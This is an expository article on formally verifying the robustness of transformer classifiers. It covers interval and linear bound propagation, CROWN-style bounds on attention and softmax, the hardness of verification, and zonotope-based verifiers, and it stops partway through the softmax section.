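# Robustness verification of transformers: results on toy models and their limits

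## What it means to verify a transformer's robustness

Robustness verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a neural network's prediction stays the same for every input in a stated set. It belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems instead of testing them on samples. Researchers want such proofs because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ only slightly from an ordinary one but change the network's output. For example, a sentiment classifier may rate a film review as positive, then rate it as negative after someone replaces one word with a synonym. Testing can find such cases but cannot rule them out, because there are usually too many possible changes to try, and often infinitely many.

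Researchers were late to verify transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image models. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified small networks from a prototype of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first method for transformers. In his lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) still knows of only a few works on transformers, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the subject as "at a very early stage".

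### The formal problem

A text classifier first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, called the token's embedding. The rest of the network takes the sequence of embeddings, $X_0 = (x_0^{(1)}, \dots, x_0^{(n)})$, as its input, computes one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Let $y_c(X)$ be the score of the correct class $c$ on input $X$, and $y_r(X)$ the score of another class $r$. If $y_c(X) - y_r(X)$ is positive, the classifier does not predict $r$.

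The perturbation set is the set of changed inputs that the proof must cover. It is usually a ball, which contains every point within some distance $\epsilon$ of the original input. The distance depends on the choice of norm, written $\ell_p$. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change in any single coordinate, so an $\ell_\infty$ ball is a box. The $\ell_2$ distance is straight-line distance, and the $\ell_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute changes. If two coordinates each move by 0.1, the new point is 0.1 away in $\ell_\infty$ distance, about 0.14 in $\ell_2$ and 0.2 in $\ell_1$. Shi and colleagues pick some positions in the sentence, let the embedding at each one move within its own ball, and hold all the other words fixed.

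Robustness then comes down to one number,

$$\delta_\epsilon = \min_{X \in S_\epsilon} \big( y_c(X) - y_r(X) \big),$$

where $S_\epsilon$ is the perturbation set. If $\delta_\epsilon$ is positive, no input in the set lets the rival overtake the correct class. With more than two classes there is one such minimum for each rival, and all of them have to be positive.

Computing $\delta_\epsilon$ exactly usually takes too much computation, so most verifiers compute a provable lower bound instead. If that bound is positive, the minimum $\delta_\epsilon$ is positive too, which completes the proof for every point in the set, including those the network is never run on.

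A certificate also covers nothing outside the set. Most points in a ball around a word's embedding are not the embedding of any word, so a certificate for the ball protects against many inputs that no one could type. A good synonym may also have an embedding outside the ball, where the certificate doesn't apply. Liu and colleagues are careful to say that a certified ball relieves the worry about synonym substitutions *within* that region.

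As $\epsilon$ grows, the set grows, so the minimum over it can only stay the same or fall. Each input therefore has a true radius, the value of $\epsilon$ at which the prediction first changes. An attack gives an upper bound on this radius by searching for a changed input that the network gets wrong. If it finds one at distance 0.08, the true radius is at most 0.08. A verifier gives a lower bound by proving that the prediction stays constant. If it succeeds for $\epsilon = 0.03$ and fails at anything larger, then 0.03 is the certified radius, and the true radius is at least 0.03. The true radius lies somewhere between these bounds, but neither tool determines where. A better attack or a tighter verifier may narrow the range.

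### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is asked about. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Completeness is computationally demanding. Katz and colleagues prove that the rules of their procedure have both properties. Any derivation that reaches an answer reaches the right one, and every starting problem has some derivation that reaches an answer.

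Most verifiers for transformers are sound and incomplete. Suppose one returns a lower bound of −0.4 on the score difference. The true minimum might be −0.4, in which case some allowed change flips the prediction, or it might be +0.3, in which case no allowed change does and the bound is just loose. Liu and colleagues call the second case a false alarm. A failed proof therefore does not show that the model is fragile. Only a concrete input with a wrong prediction shows that. This matters when comparing certified radii across models, because a model can have a small certified radius either because it is less robust or because the verifier's bounds are loose for its structure.

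A soundness proof normally assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round, so the proof may not cover the implementation. Katz and colleagues ran their procedure in floating-point arithmetic and left stronger guarantees to future work. They suggested replaying the solutions in precise arithmetic or producing proofs for an outside program to check.

### Intervals and linear bounds

The simplest way to obtain a lower bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lower and an upper limit for each number through the network. When the network adds two numbers, IBP adds their lower limits and their upper limits. When the network applies a function that never decreases, IBP applies the function to both limits. The limits form an axis-aligned box around each layer's possible values. IBP needs only two forward passes, which *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training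 Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) gives as its practical appeal.

An interval doesn't record where a number came from. Suppose $x$ lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and we compute $x - x$. The answer is always 0, but IBP uses only the limits of each term. It subtracts the largest second term from the smallest first term to get 0 − 1 = −1, and the smallest second term from the largest first term to get 1 − 0 = 1. The resulting interval, from −1 to 1, is sound because it contains the true answer, but useless because it allows for the impossible case in which $x$ is 1 in one place and 0 in the other.

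Networks reuse the same quantities constantly, so errors of this sort accumulate. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, acknowledge that the IBP bound "can be quite weak for general networks". They put the bound into the training objective, so that the network adapts until the bound is tight. This does not tighten the bound for a network already trained in the ordinary way.

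Linear bound propagation keeps more information. For each number in the network, it stores a lower and an upper bound, each a linear function of earlier numbers, and substitutes these backwards until they depend only on the input. The best-known version is CROWN, a method for feed-forward networks. The expression $x - x$ correctly comes out as zero, because the two terms cancel as symbols before the input limits are substituted. The method handles additions and multiplications by fixed weights exactly, so only the nonlinear operations need a relaxation, which is a simpler set or function that encloses the true one.

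The standard case is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns $\max(0, x)$. It needs a relaxation only when the limits on $x$ allow both positive and negative values. Otherwise, it equals either $x$ or zero over the whole range, so it is linear.

Let $x$ lie between −1 and 3. The true graph runs flat at zero from −1 to 0 and then climbs to 3. The lowest straight line that stays on or above it joins the two end points, which gives

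$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le 0.75x + 0.75.$$

At $x = 0$ this line is at 0.75 while the true value is 0, so the relaxation is loose there. Any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 is a valid lower bound, including the two extremes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge 0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge x$.

Now let the score difference of a tiny network be $1.5 + x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with $x$ in the same range. Its true minimum is 0.5, at $x = -1$. IBP bounds $x$ between −1 and 3 and, separately, the ReLU between 0 and 3, which gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 3 = −2.5. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove robustness. Replacing the ReLU with the line above gives a lower bound of $0.25x + 0.75$, which is smallest at $x = -1$, where it equals 0.5. This bound is positive, and here it matches the true minimum.

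The verifier can also fail to prove that a safe prediction is safe. If the score difference is instead $0.25 - 0.5x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, its true minimum is 0.25, at $x = 0$, so the prediction is safe. But the verifier gets a lower bound of −0.25 with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge x$ and −1.25 with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge 0$. Both bounds are negative, so both give false alarms. One solution is to pick a better line, and a slope of one half works in this example. The other is to split the range at zero. The ReLU is exactly 0 for $x$ between −1 and 0 and exactly $x$ for $x$ between 0 and 3, so the minimum in both parts is 0.25 with no relaxation. Splitting repeatedly until the verifier has proved or refuted every piece is called branch and bound.

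### Why exact answers are expensive

Splitting gives a complete verification method for ReLU networks, but it can require a lot of computation. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes the basic step, in which the verifier takes one ReLU whose input could still have either sign and creates two new problems, one for each phase. A network with $n$ ReLUs therefore has up to $2^n$ combinations of phases. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified had 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to $2^{300}$ combinations, a 91-digit number.

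In practice, most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs never arise. The running example in *Reluplex* is a network with two ReLUs whose output always equals its input, in effect $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Two ReLUs could give four cases, but only two occur for nonzero inputs, because one ReLU is active exactly when the other is not. The procedure postpones splitting into cases to take advantage of this. It starts from an assignment of values that may violate some of the ReLUs and repairs the violations one at a time. In the version given in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), it splits on a ReLU only after that ReLU has needed repair more than a set number of times. Katz and colleagues used this procedure to prove, for instance, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

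No shortcut can make verification fast for every ReLU network unless P = NP. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying these networks is NP-complete by encoding a logic problem called 3-SAT in a network. The problem is to decide whether letters can be assigned true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where the clauses look like "A or B or C" and "not A or B or not C". Nobody knows an algorithm that always solves 3-SAT in time that grows polynomially with the length of the list, and most researchers believe none exists.

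The construction is short. Let each letter be an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of $x$ is $1 - x$, which is linear. For a clause with entries $q_1, q_2, q_3$ the network computes

$$1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big).$$

If all three entries are 0, this gives 0. If at least one is 1, it gives exactly 1, because the ReLU stops a clause with two or three true entries from counting more than once. The network then adds up the values for all the clauses, and the total reaches the number of clauses only if every clause holds.

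The inputs are real numbers, so they could still take values other than 0 and 1, such as 0.5. To rule this out, Bollig has the network also compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - r) - 0.5$ for each input $r$, which is zero only at 0 and 1, and requires the result to be zero. An algorithm that could always decide quickly whether this network reaches the full total could also decide 3-SAT quickly.

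This applies to the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. A counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it. But a certificate of robustness has to show that no counterexample exists, and nobody knows of evidence for this that is always comparably short.

Theoretical results are even more limited outside ReLU networks. Bollig shows that deciding specifications that may use networks with activation functions such as the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent is equivalent to Tarski's problem about real arithmetic with exponentials. It is unknown whether any algorithm solves that problem. The softmax in a transformer also contains exponentials. Researchers have since studied the separate question of how hard attention is to certify on its own, using single heads of GPT-2.

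### What a transformer layer adds

The transformers in this literature are mostly encoders, which process a whole sequence at once and then classify it. The network adds a position vector to each token's embedding, then passes the resulting sequence through a stack of layers with the same structure.

A layer begins with self-attention. From the vector at each position it computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the vector with a fixed matrix. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divided by a fixed constant. For each position $i$ the softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

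$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{a_{ik}}}.$$

The attention weights are positive and sum to 1. The output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of all the values. A layer usually runs several such attention heads in parallel and combines their outputs with another fixed matrix.

A residual connection adds the layer's input back to the attention output, and a normalization step rescales the result. A small feed-forward network, typically two linear maps with a ReLU between them, then processes each position separately, followed by a second residual connection and normalization. After the last layer, a pooling step reduces the sequence to one vector of class scores.

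Existing verification methods already handle much of a transformer. Queries, keys, values and residual connections are linear, and the feed-forward part is an ordinary ReLU network. Shi and colleagues identify two features of self-attention that feed-forward networks do not have.

They call the first cross-nonlinearity, which means that attention multiplies and divides quantities that both vary. In a feed-forward network, every multiplication has a fixed weight on one side, but in an attention score the query and the key both depend on the input. Interval arithmetic handles this badly because, as with $x - x$, it treats the two quantities as independent. If a query and a key both equal $x$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, their product $x^2$ is never negative, but interval arithmetic gives it a range of −1 to 1.

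The softmax and the weighted sum loosen the bounds further. Suppose two tokens each have a score between −1 and 1 and a value of exactly 1. The weights sum to 1, so the output is 1 regardless of the scores. But each weight on its own can be anything from about 0.12 to 0.88, so a verifier that ignores the connection between them can prove only that the output lies between 0.24 and 1.76.

The second feature is cross-position dependency, which means that the output at each position depends on the input at every position. A recurrent network reads a text word by word, so each step depends only on the current input and the state left by the previous step. Suppose that one word varies in a review of 20 tokens given to a transformer. The first layer has 400 scores per head, of which only 39 involve the varying word, and the query and key both vary in just one. But every position attends to that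 word, so all 20 vectors vary after the first layer, and each of the 400 scores in the second layer is a sum of products of two varying quantities. Tracking all these dependencies back to the input takes a lot of time and memory, but dropping them leaves the verifier with only interval bounds. Shi and colleagues sought a compromise, using linear bounds on each product and a less computationally demanding way of carrying them through the attention step.

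## The first verifier: linear bounds on one- to three-layer text classifiers

Shi and colleagues based their verifier on CROWN, a method that propagates linear bounds through feed-forward networks. Later papers call the verifier CROWN-BaF because it propagates bounds both backward and forward. Most of its additions concern attention, for which CROWN has no bounds.

### Backward substitution in CROWN

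Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, bound a network's output by working back from the output to the input. For a lower bound, they check the sign of the weight that multiplies each ReLU. If the weight is positive, they replace the ReLU with its lower line, since a smaller value there makes the output smaller. If the weight is negative, they use the upper line, since subtracting more also makes the output smaller. This gives a lower bound that is linear in the values entering those ReLUs. Multiplying out the fixed weights makes the bound linear in the outputs of the ReLUs one layer back, and they repeat the step until only the input is left.

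Consider a network with two inputs and the score difference

$$2.75 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

Let the original input be $(1, 0)$ and let each coordinate move by up to 1. The number $z$ inside each ReLU then lies between −1 and 3, the same range as in the earlier ReLU example. The first ReLU has a positive weight and gets the lower line $z$, and the second has a negative weight and gets the upper line $0.75z + 0.75$. The result simplifies to

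$$2 + 0.25x_1 + 1.75x_2.$$

At the original input this equals 2.25. Moving each coordinate by 1 in the direction that lowers it reduces it by 0.25 + 1.75 = 2, so the lower bound is 0.25 and the prediction is safe. The true minimum is 0.75. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 2.75 + 0 − 3 = −0.25, which is negative and so doesn't prove that the prediction is safe.

The last step has a closed form for every $\ell_p$ ball. The smallest value of a linear function $w^\top x + b$ over a ball of size $\epsilon$ around $x_0$ is

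$$w^\top x_0 + b - \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_q, \qquad \text{where } \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1.$$

For a box, the penalty is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, as in the example. For an $\ell_2$ ball it is $\epsilon$ times the length of the coefficient vector, and for an $\ell_1$ ball it is $\epsilon$ times the largest absolute coefficient. Each perturbed word in a sentence has its own ball, so the verifier subtracts one penalty per perturbed word. This is one reason two-word certificates are harder to get than one-word certificates.

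The lines for a ReLU depend on the range of its input, so the verifier first has to compute the ranges in all the earlier layers, by running the same substitution from each layer in turn. For a network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons each, the total work is proportional to $m^2 n^3$. This is a lot of computation for a large network, but it avoids the exponential growth that comes with splitting on ReLUs. Zhang and colleagues obtained a bound for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. They note that Reluplex can take several hours on a network of 300 neurons, although it returns the exact minimum distance to an adversarial example.

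They also choose the lower line separately for each ReLU. Its slope is 1 if the positive part of the range is at least as long as the negative part, and 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the true function. This raised the certified radii by up to 26% compared with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives both lines the same slope.

To find a certified radius, the verifier tries a value of $\epsilon$, raises it if the proof succeeds, lowers it if the proof fails, and stops once the remaining interval is small enough. It must recompute all the lines for each value, because a larger ball means wider ranges and looser lines.

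### A plane under a product

An attention score is a sum of products $qk$, with one entry from a query and one from a key. If both vary, the product is a curved surface over a rectangle, and a linear bound on it is a plane. Let $q$ lie between $q_L$ and $q_U$, and $k$ between $k_L$ and $k_U$. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, who restate the bounds, Shi and colleagues use

$$k_L\, q + q_L\, k - q_L k_L \;\le\; qk \;\le\; k_U\, q + q_L\, k - q_L k_U .$$

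Both planes are valid bounds throughout the rectangle. The product minus the lower plane equals $(q - q_L)(k - k_L)$, and the upper plane minus the product equals $(q - q_L)(k_U - k)$. Neither difference can be negative, because $q \ge q_L$ and $k_L \le k \le k_U$ inside the rectangle.

If $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1, the lower plane for $xy$ is $-x - y - 1$. The plane has the following values at the four corners of the square.

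| Corner $(x, y)$ | True product | Lower plane | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −3 | 4 |

The plane is exact along the two edges where $x$ or $y$ equals −1 and drops further below the surface towards the corner $(1, 1)$, where it is 4 too low. A second plane, exact along the other two edges, is equally valid, and later verifiers combine the two.

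As a bound on the product alone, this plane is worse than an interval. Its lowest value on the square is −3, while interval arithmetic correctly gives −1. The plane helps when the product appears together with other terms. For example, the true minimum of $x + y + xy$ on the same square is −1. Interval arithmetic adds the minima of the three terms and gets −3. With the plane, the terms in $x$ and $y$ cancel and leave exactly −1. The residual connections and weighted sums in a transformer constantly combine products with other terms in this way, though the cancellation is rarely so complete.

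The average gap over the rectangle is a quarter of the product of the widths of the two factors' ranges. If one factor is constant, the plane is exact. When only one word is perturbed, this is true of every score in the first attention layer except the word's score with itself. From the second layer on, every score needs the planes.

The errors also add up within a single score. In a model with a hidden size of 256 and four heads, each head usually has 64 dimensions, so a score is a sum of 64 products. If every query and key entry ranged from −1 to 1, an average gap of 1 per product would add up to 64, or 8 after the usual division by the square root of 64. The softmax exponentiates each score, so an error of 8 changes the exponential by a factor of about 3,000. The ranges have to be much narrower than this for the bounds to be useful.

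### The softmax in pieces

For the softmax, the verifier splits the formula $e^{a_i} / \sum_j e^{a_j}$ into operations that it can bound in turn. It first bounds each exponential by two straight lines. The exponential curves upwards, so the line joining its two end points lies above it and any tangent lies below it. Adding the exponentials is linear and introduces no further error. The verifier then treats the division as a reciprocal followed by a multiplication. The reciprocal of a positive number also curves upwards, so the verifier bounds it by two lines constructed in the same way. It bounds the multiplication with planes, as it did for the attention scores.

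The tangent that bounds each exponential from below has to stay positive over the whole input range. If the lower bounds on all the exponentials reach zero, so does the lower bound on their sum, and the sum's reciprocal then has no finite upper bound. For example, between −1 and 1, the tangent at 0 is $1 + x$, which reaches zero at −1. To keep the line positive, the tangent has to touch the curve less than 1 above the lower end of the range.

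Each of these pieces is loose on a wide range and fits far better on a narrow one. Suppose two tokens each have a score between −1 and 1. When both scores are 0, the upper line for each exponential gives 1.54, while the true value is 1. The sum of the two exponentials lies between 0.74 and 5.44. When the sum is 2, the upper line for its reciprocal gives 1.04, about twice the true value of 0.5. For scores between −0.1 and 0.1, the upper line for the exponential is only 0.005 too high at 0.

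Another weakness of the multiplication is that its planes have to be valid on the whole rectangle of values, including corners that the softmax never reaches. In the example, the exponential of the first score can be as large as 2.72 and the reciprocal of the sum can be as large as 1.36, which together would give an attention weight of 3.69. These two maxima cannot occur together, because a large exponential also makes the sum large and its reciprocal small. The actual weight never exceeds 0.88.

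In *GaLileo* (2024), Zhang, Shen and colleagues call this the main limitation of the early verifiers. They argue that relaxing each piece separately ignores how the softmax's inputs depend on one another, and that the resulting error accumulates from layer to layer. Their method bounds the softmax as one function of all its inputs.

The weighted sum of the values also multiplies two varying factors, so the verifier uses the planes again. One attention layer therefore contains three rounds of products, and each round starts from ranges that the previous one widened.

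### Forward through attention, backward elsewhere

In principle the verifier could now run CROWN's backward substitution through the whole network, but attention makes this computationally demanding. A feed-forward layer processes each position in the sentence separately, so substituting backwards through it involves only one position. Substituting backwards through attention brings in all the positions at once, and the verifier then has to keep a matrix of coefficients for each of them.

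Suppose the network has $m$ layers, counting the attention and feed-forward parts separately, and the sentence has $n$ tokens. (In the discussion of CROWN above, $n$ was the number of neurons.) The verifier must compute ranges at each position in each layer, which makes $mn$ cases. In each case, the substitution passes through up to $m$ earlier layers, and each of those layers may require a matrix for each of the $n$ positions. The number of matrices therefore grows in proportion to $m^2n^2$.

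Shi and colleagues reduce this by changing direction inside attention. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the two directions in general terms. Backward mode is the substitution that CROWN uses. In forward mode, the verifier starts with the input and bounds each new quantity below and above by linear functions of the input.

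In the mixed scheme, the forward mode carries these pairs through the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum. This gives the verifier linear bounds on the attention output in terms of the perturbed embeddings. The bounds have few variables because only one or two words vary. A backward substitution from a later layer can stop at the nearest attention output and use the bounds stored there. Until then it stays at one position, so it needs one matrix per layer instead of $n$. This reduces the total to order $m^2n$, a 32-fold reduction for a sentence of 32 tokens.

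The forward mode gives looser bounds because it fixes both lines for a quantity before taking into account how later layers use it. For instance, let $t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 3, and let a later layer compute $t - t$. Backward substitution adds up the coefficients of $t$ first and gets zero, so it never needs a line for the ReLU. The forward mode has already replaced $t$ with the lower line $x$ and the upper line $0.75x + 0.75$. It subtracts one from the other and gets a range from −1 to 1.

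Shi and colleagues compared three orders of propagation on smaller models, because the fully backward order needs too much computation for larger ones. The fully forward order was the fastest but gave clearly smaller certified radii. The mixed order gave nearly the same radii as the fully backward order in a fraction of the time. Most of the benefit of working backwards therefore seems to come from the parts outside attention, at least in models this shallow.

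These bounds were derived by hand for one architecture. Xu and colleagues compare this to working out the gradients of every new network by hand, as researchers did before automatic differentiation. Their library, auto_LiRPA, automatically propagates linear bounds through a network's graph of operations. The bounds are also differentiable, so researchers can train a transformer to have tight bounds instead of only measuring how tight they are after training.

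### The experiments

Shi and colleagues tested the verifier on sentiment classifiers for two English datasets, Yelp reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews. The transformers had up to three layers, four attention heads and a hidden size of 256. Their layer normalization omitted the division by the standard deviation, which made the models easier to verify. For each model, the verifier ran on 10 test sentences of at most 32 tokens, with one or two perturbed words. Perturbing two words gives many cases per sentence, since a 32-token sentence has 496 pairs of positions. But with only 10 sentences, small differences between the averages mean little.

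To judge the certified radii, Shi and colleagues needed an upper bound on the true radius. They searched the vocabulary for the word closest to the original whose substitution changes the prediction, and used the distance between the two embeddings as the upper bound. The following table gives the results for one perturbed word and the $\ell_2$ norm.

| Layers | Yelp: average certified radius | Yelp: share of the upper bound | SST: share of the upper bound |
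|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 48% | 69% |
| 2 | 0.149 | 14% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.072 | 7% | 29% |

Interval bound propagation did far worse on the same models. Its radii were below 0.001 even with one layer, and each additional layer reduced them by a factor of hundreds or more. Without linear bounds, there would be practically nothing to report for these classifiers, and this comparison is the paper's strongest result.

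The percentages are harder to interpret because the search for an upper bound considers only the embeddings of real words, which are isolated points in a 256-dimensional space, while the certificate also covers the points between them. An attack that moves through the space continuously, for example by following the gradient of the score difference, might find a harmful point much closer than the nearest harmful word. The true radius would then be well below the upper bound, and the certified radius would be a larger share of it. If the true average for the one-layer Yelp model were 0.6, for instance, a certified radius of 0.483 would be 80% of it, not 48%. The percentages may therefore understate how close the verifier comes to the true radius, by an amount that can't be determined from these data.

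If only word substitutions matter, however, the upper bound is the relevant distance. In the Yelp models, the nearest word that changed the prediction was about 1 away on average, while the certified ball around a word in the three-layer model had a radius of 0.072. Most substitutions that leave the prediction unchanged lie outside a ball that small.

### Why the radius falls with depth

The average certified radius on Yelp was less than a sixth as large for three layers as for one. Dividing the radii by the percentages gives an upper bound close to 1 at every depth, so the deeper models were no easier to flip by changing a single word. They may have been easier to flip with an embedding that lies between words, but the experiment could not detect this.

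The structure of the bounds gives good reason to attribute much of the fall in certified radius with depth to the verifier. The gap left by a bounding plane grows with the product of the widths of two ranges, and each layer passes its widened ranges on to the next. The search for a certified radius can compensate only by shrinking the ball until the ranges are narrow enough everywhere. This kind of verifier would therefore certify smaller radii for deeper models even if all the models were equally robust.

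Later verifiers support this reading. If a second sound verifier certifies a larger radius for the same model and input, the first verifier's radius was too small by at least the ratio of the two. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021) uses zonotopes instead of pairs of linear bounds and reports average certified radii 28 times as large as the previous state of the art. On Yelp and SST classifiers of various depths and widths, *GaLileo* certifies radii up to 3.24 times as large as those of CROWN-BaF in similar running time. These results are for other trained models, so they do not show how loose the bounds were on the original ones, only that the method can certify radii much smaller than the true ones.

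Shi and colleagues also used the radii to estimate how much each word matters to the prediction. They certified the words of a sentence one at a time and treated a small radius as a sign that the word is important. They report that the radii consistently reflect the importance of different words for the sentiment. This is plausible, since the classifier should tolerate a larger change to "the" than to "terrible". As with any incomplete verifier, a small certified radius can also come from loose bounds, but the looseness is probably more even across words in the same sentence and model than across models of different depth.

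The experiments leave out BERT, the pre-trained encoder that was then the usual starting point for text classifiers. Shi and colleagues considered such large pre-trained models too challenging to verify tightly with the methods of the time. The certified radius shrinks with depth, and the base version of BERT has 12 layers and a hidden size of 768. If the Yelp radius only halved with each layer beyond the third, it would be about 0.00014 at 12 layers. This is a rough extrapolation from three data points, but a certificate that small would be of little use. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still used the method as their state-of-the-art baseline, on 10 models that included TinyBERT, a much smaller network trained to imitate BERT.

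## Zonotopes, from sentiment classifiers to GPT models

In forward mode, a pair of linear bounds gives the range of a number but does not record what determines its value within that range, so the verifier in the earlier example could not establish that $t - t$ is zero. Zonotopes keep this information. A zonotope is the set of points formed by adding a weighted sum of noise variables, each ranging from −1 to 1, to a centre. All the numbers in a layer share the same noise variables, so a verifier can detect when two of them rise and fall together.

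According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Girard introduced zonotopes in 2005 to check systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, and Gehr and colleagues first used them on neural networks in 2018. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues applied them to transformers in 2021 with a verifier called DeepT.

### How a zonotope carries dependence

Suppose a classifier's two scores are

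$$u = 3 + z_1 + 0.5z_2, \qquad v = 1 + z_1 - 0.5z_2,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are noise variables. On its own, $u$ lies between 1.5 and 4.5, and $v$ lies between −0.5 and 2.5. Interval arithmetic subtracts the largest $v$ from the smallest $u$ and gets −1, so it cannot prove that $u$ stays ahead. In the zonotope, $z_1$ cancels and leaves $u - v = 2 + z_2$. This is never below 1, so the prediction is safe.

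*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), which uses zonotopes to certify fairness properties of language models, divides verification into three steps. The verifier writes the perturbation set as a zonotope, passes it through every layer, and checks whether the result overlaps the set of unsafe outputs. Linear layers introduce no error. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that the verifier applies the layer's matrix to the centre and to the weights of each noise variable, and the result is again a zonotope. To find a number's range, the verifier adds the absolute values of that number's weights and moves that far from the centre in both directions.

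A ReLU whose input can have either sign needs a relaxation and one new noise variable. Take again an input $x$ between −1 and 3, written as $x = 1 + 2z_1$. The true graph lies between two parallel lines, $0.75x$ and $0.75x + 0.75$. The verifier follows the middle of this strip and lets a new variable $z_2$ cover the distance to its edges:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 0.75x + 0.375 + 0.375z_2 = 1.125 + 1.5z_1 + 0.375z_2.$$

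The relaxation error now has its own noise variable. If a later layer computes $t - t$ with $t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, both noise variables cancel and the result is exactly zero, without backward substitution. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how the verification toolbox CORA handles other functions that act on one number at a time in the same way. CORA replaces the function with a linear approximation and bounds the approximation error with an interval.

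The drawback of this naming is that a zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so the lower and upper lines must have the same slope. In the example, the zonotope allows the ReLU to be as low as −0.75, although a ReLU is never negative. CROWN can choose the two slopes separately. For the earlier score difference $0.25 - 0.5x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the zonotope gives a lower bound of 0, which just fails to prove that the prediction is safe, while a CROWN lower line with a slope of one half succeeds.

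### Fitting a ball into a zonotope

An ordinary zonotope starts from a box, because each noise variable moves independently. This suits an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation, but the verifier has to enclose an $\ell_2$ ball in a larger box. In a 256-dimensional embedding, the corners of the smallest such box are 16 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. A certificate for the box also covers the ball, but the verifier has to prove robustness at many points that the perturbation never reaches.

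DeepT avoids this with what *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* calls a multi-norm zonotope, built to handle $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ balls. It has two kinds of noise variable:

$$x = c + \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i + \sum_j \beta_j z_j, \qquad \lVert \phi \rVert_p \le 1, \quad -1 \le z_j \le 1.$$

The variables $\phi_i$ describe the original perturbation and have to stay inside a ball together. The $z_j$ describe relaxation errors and move separately. The smallest value of $x$ is

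$$c - \lVert \alpha \rVert_q - \sum_j |\beta_j|, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1,$$

which applies the closed form from CROWN to the first kind and the usual sum to the second. For instance, let $\alpha = (3, 4)$. The perturbation can then lower $x$ by 7 if it comes from a box, by 5 if it comes from an $\ell_2$ ball, and by 4 if it comes from an $\ell_1$ ball. Linear layers work as before, since they only change the centre and the weights.

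### Fast and precise dot products

Attention scores multiply two zonotopes. Write a query entry as its centre plus a deviation, $q = q_0 + d_q$, and do the same for a key entry. Then

$$qk = q_0k_0 + q_0d_k + k_0d_q + d_qd_k.$$

The first term is constant and the next two are linear in the noise variables, so the zonotope represents all three exactly. Only $d_qd_k$ needs a relaxation. This term is small when the perturbation is small, because halving both deviations divides it by four.

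DeepT has a precise and a fast method for bounding the remainder, and they differ in how much cancellation they account for. For example, if a query has the deviations $(z_1, z_1)$ and a key has the deviations $(z_2, -z_2)$, their dot product is $z_1z_2 - z_1z_2 = 0$. The precise method combines the coefficients of each pair of noise variables before bounding anything, so its result is exactly 0. The fast method first bounds the deviations in each position and then adds up the products of those bounds. This gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the remainder is only bounded between −2 and 2. The precise method can also use the fact that a square is never negative to bound $z_1^2$ between 0 and 1, while the fast method allows −1 to 1.

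The extra precision takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 noise variables there are about half a million different pairs, and a verifier has to go through them for every attention score. The fast method needs only one pass over each vector's weights.

Neither method is always tighter than the planes of Shi and colleagues. If $x$ and $y$ are separate noise variables, their centres are zero, so the zonotope has no linear terms for the product $xy$ and replaces it with a new noise variable. The lower bound for $x + y + xy$ is then −3, while the plane gave the true minimum, −1. Zonotopes do better when the same error enters a calculation several times, for example when a residual connection and an attention head carry the same number into the next layer.

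### Softmax without the extra multiplication

The linear-bound verifier computes a softmax by multiplying an exponential by the reciprocal of a sum. DeepT first divides the numerator and the denominator by $e^{a_i}$, which gives

$$p_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{a_j - a_i}}.$$

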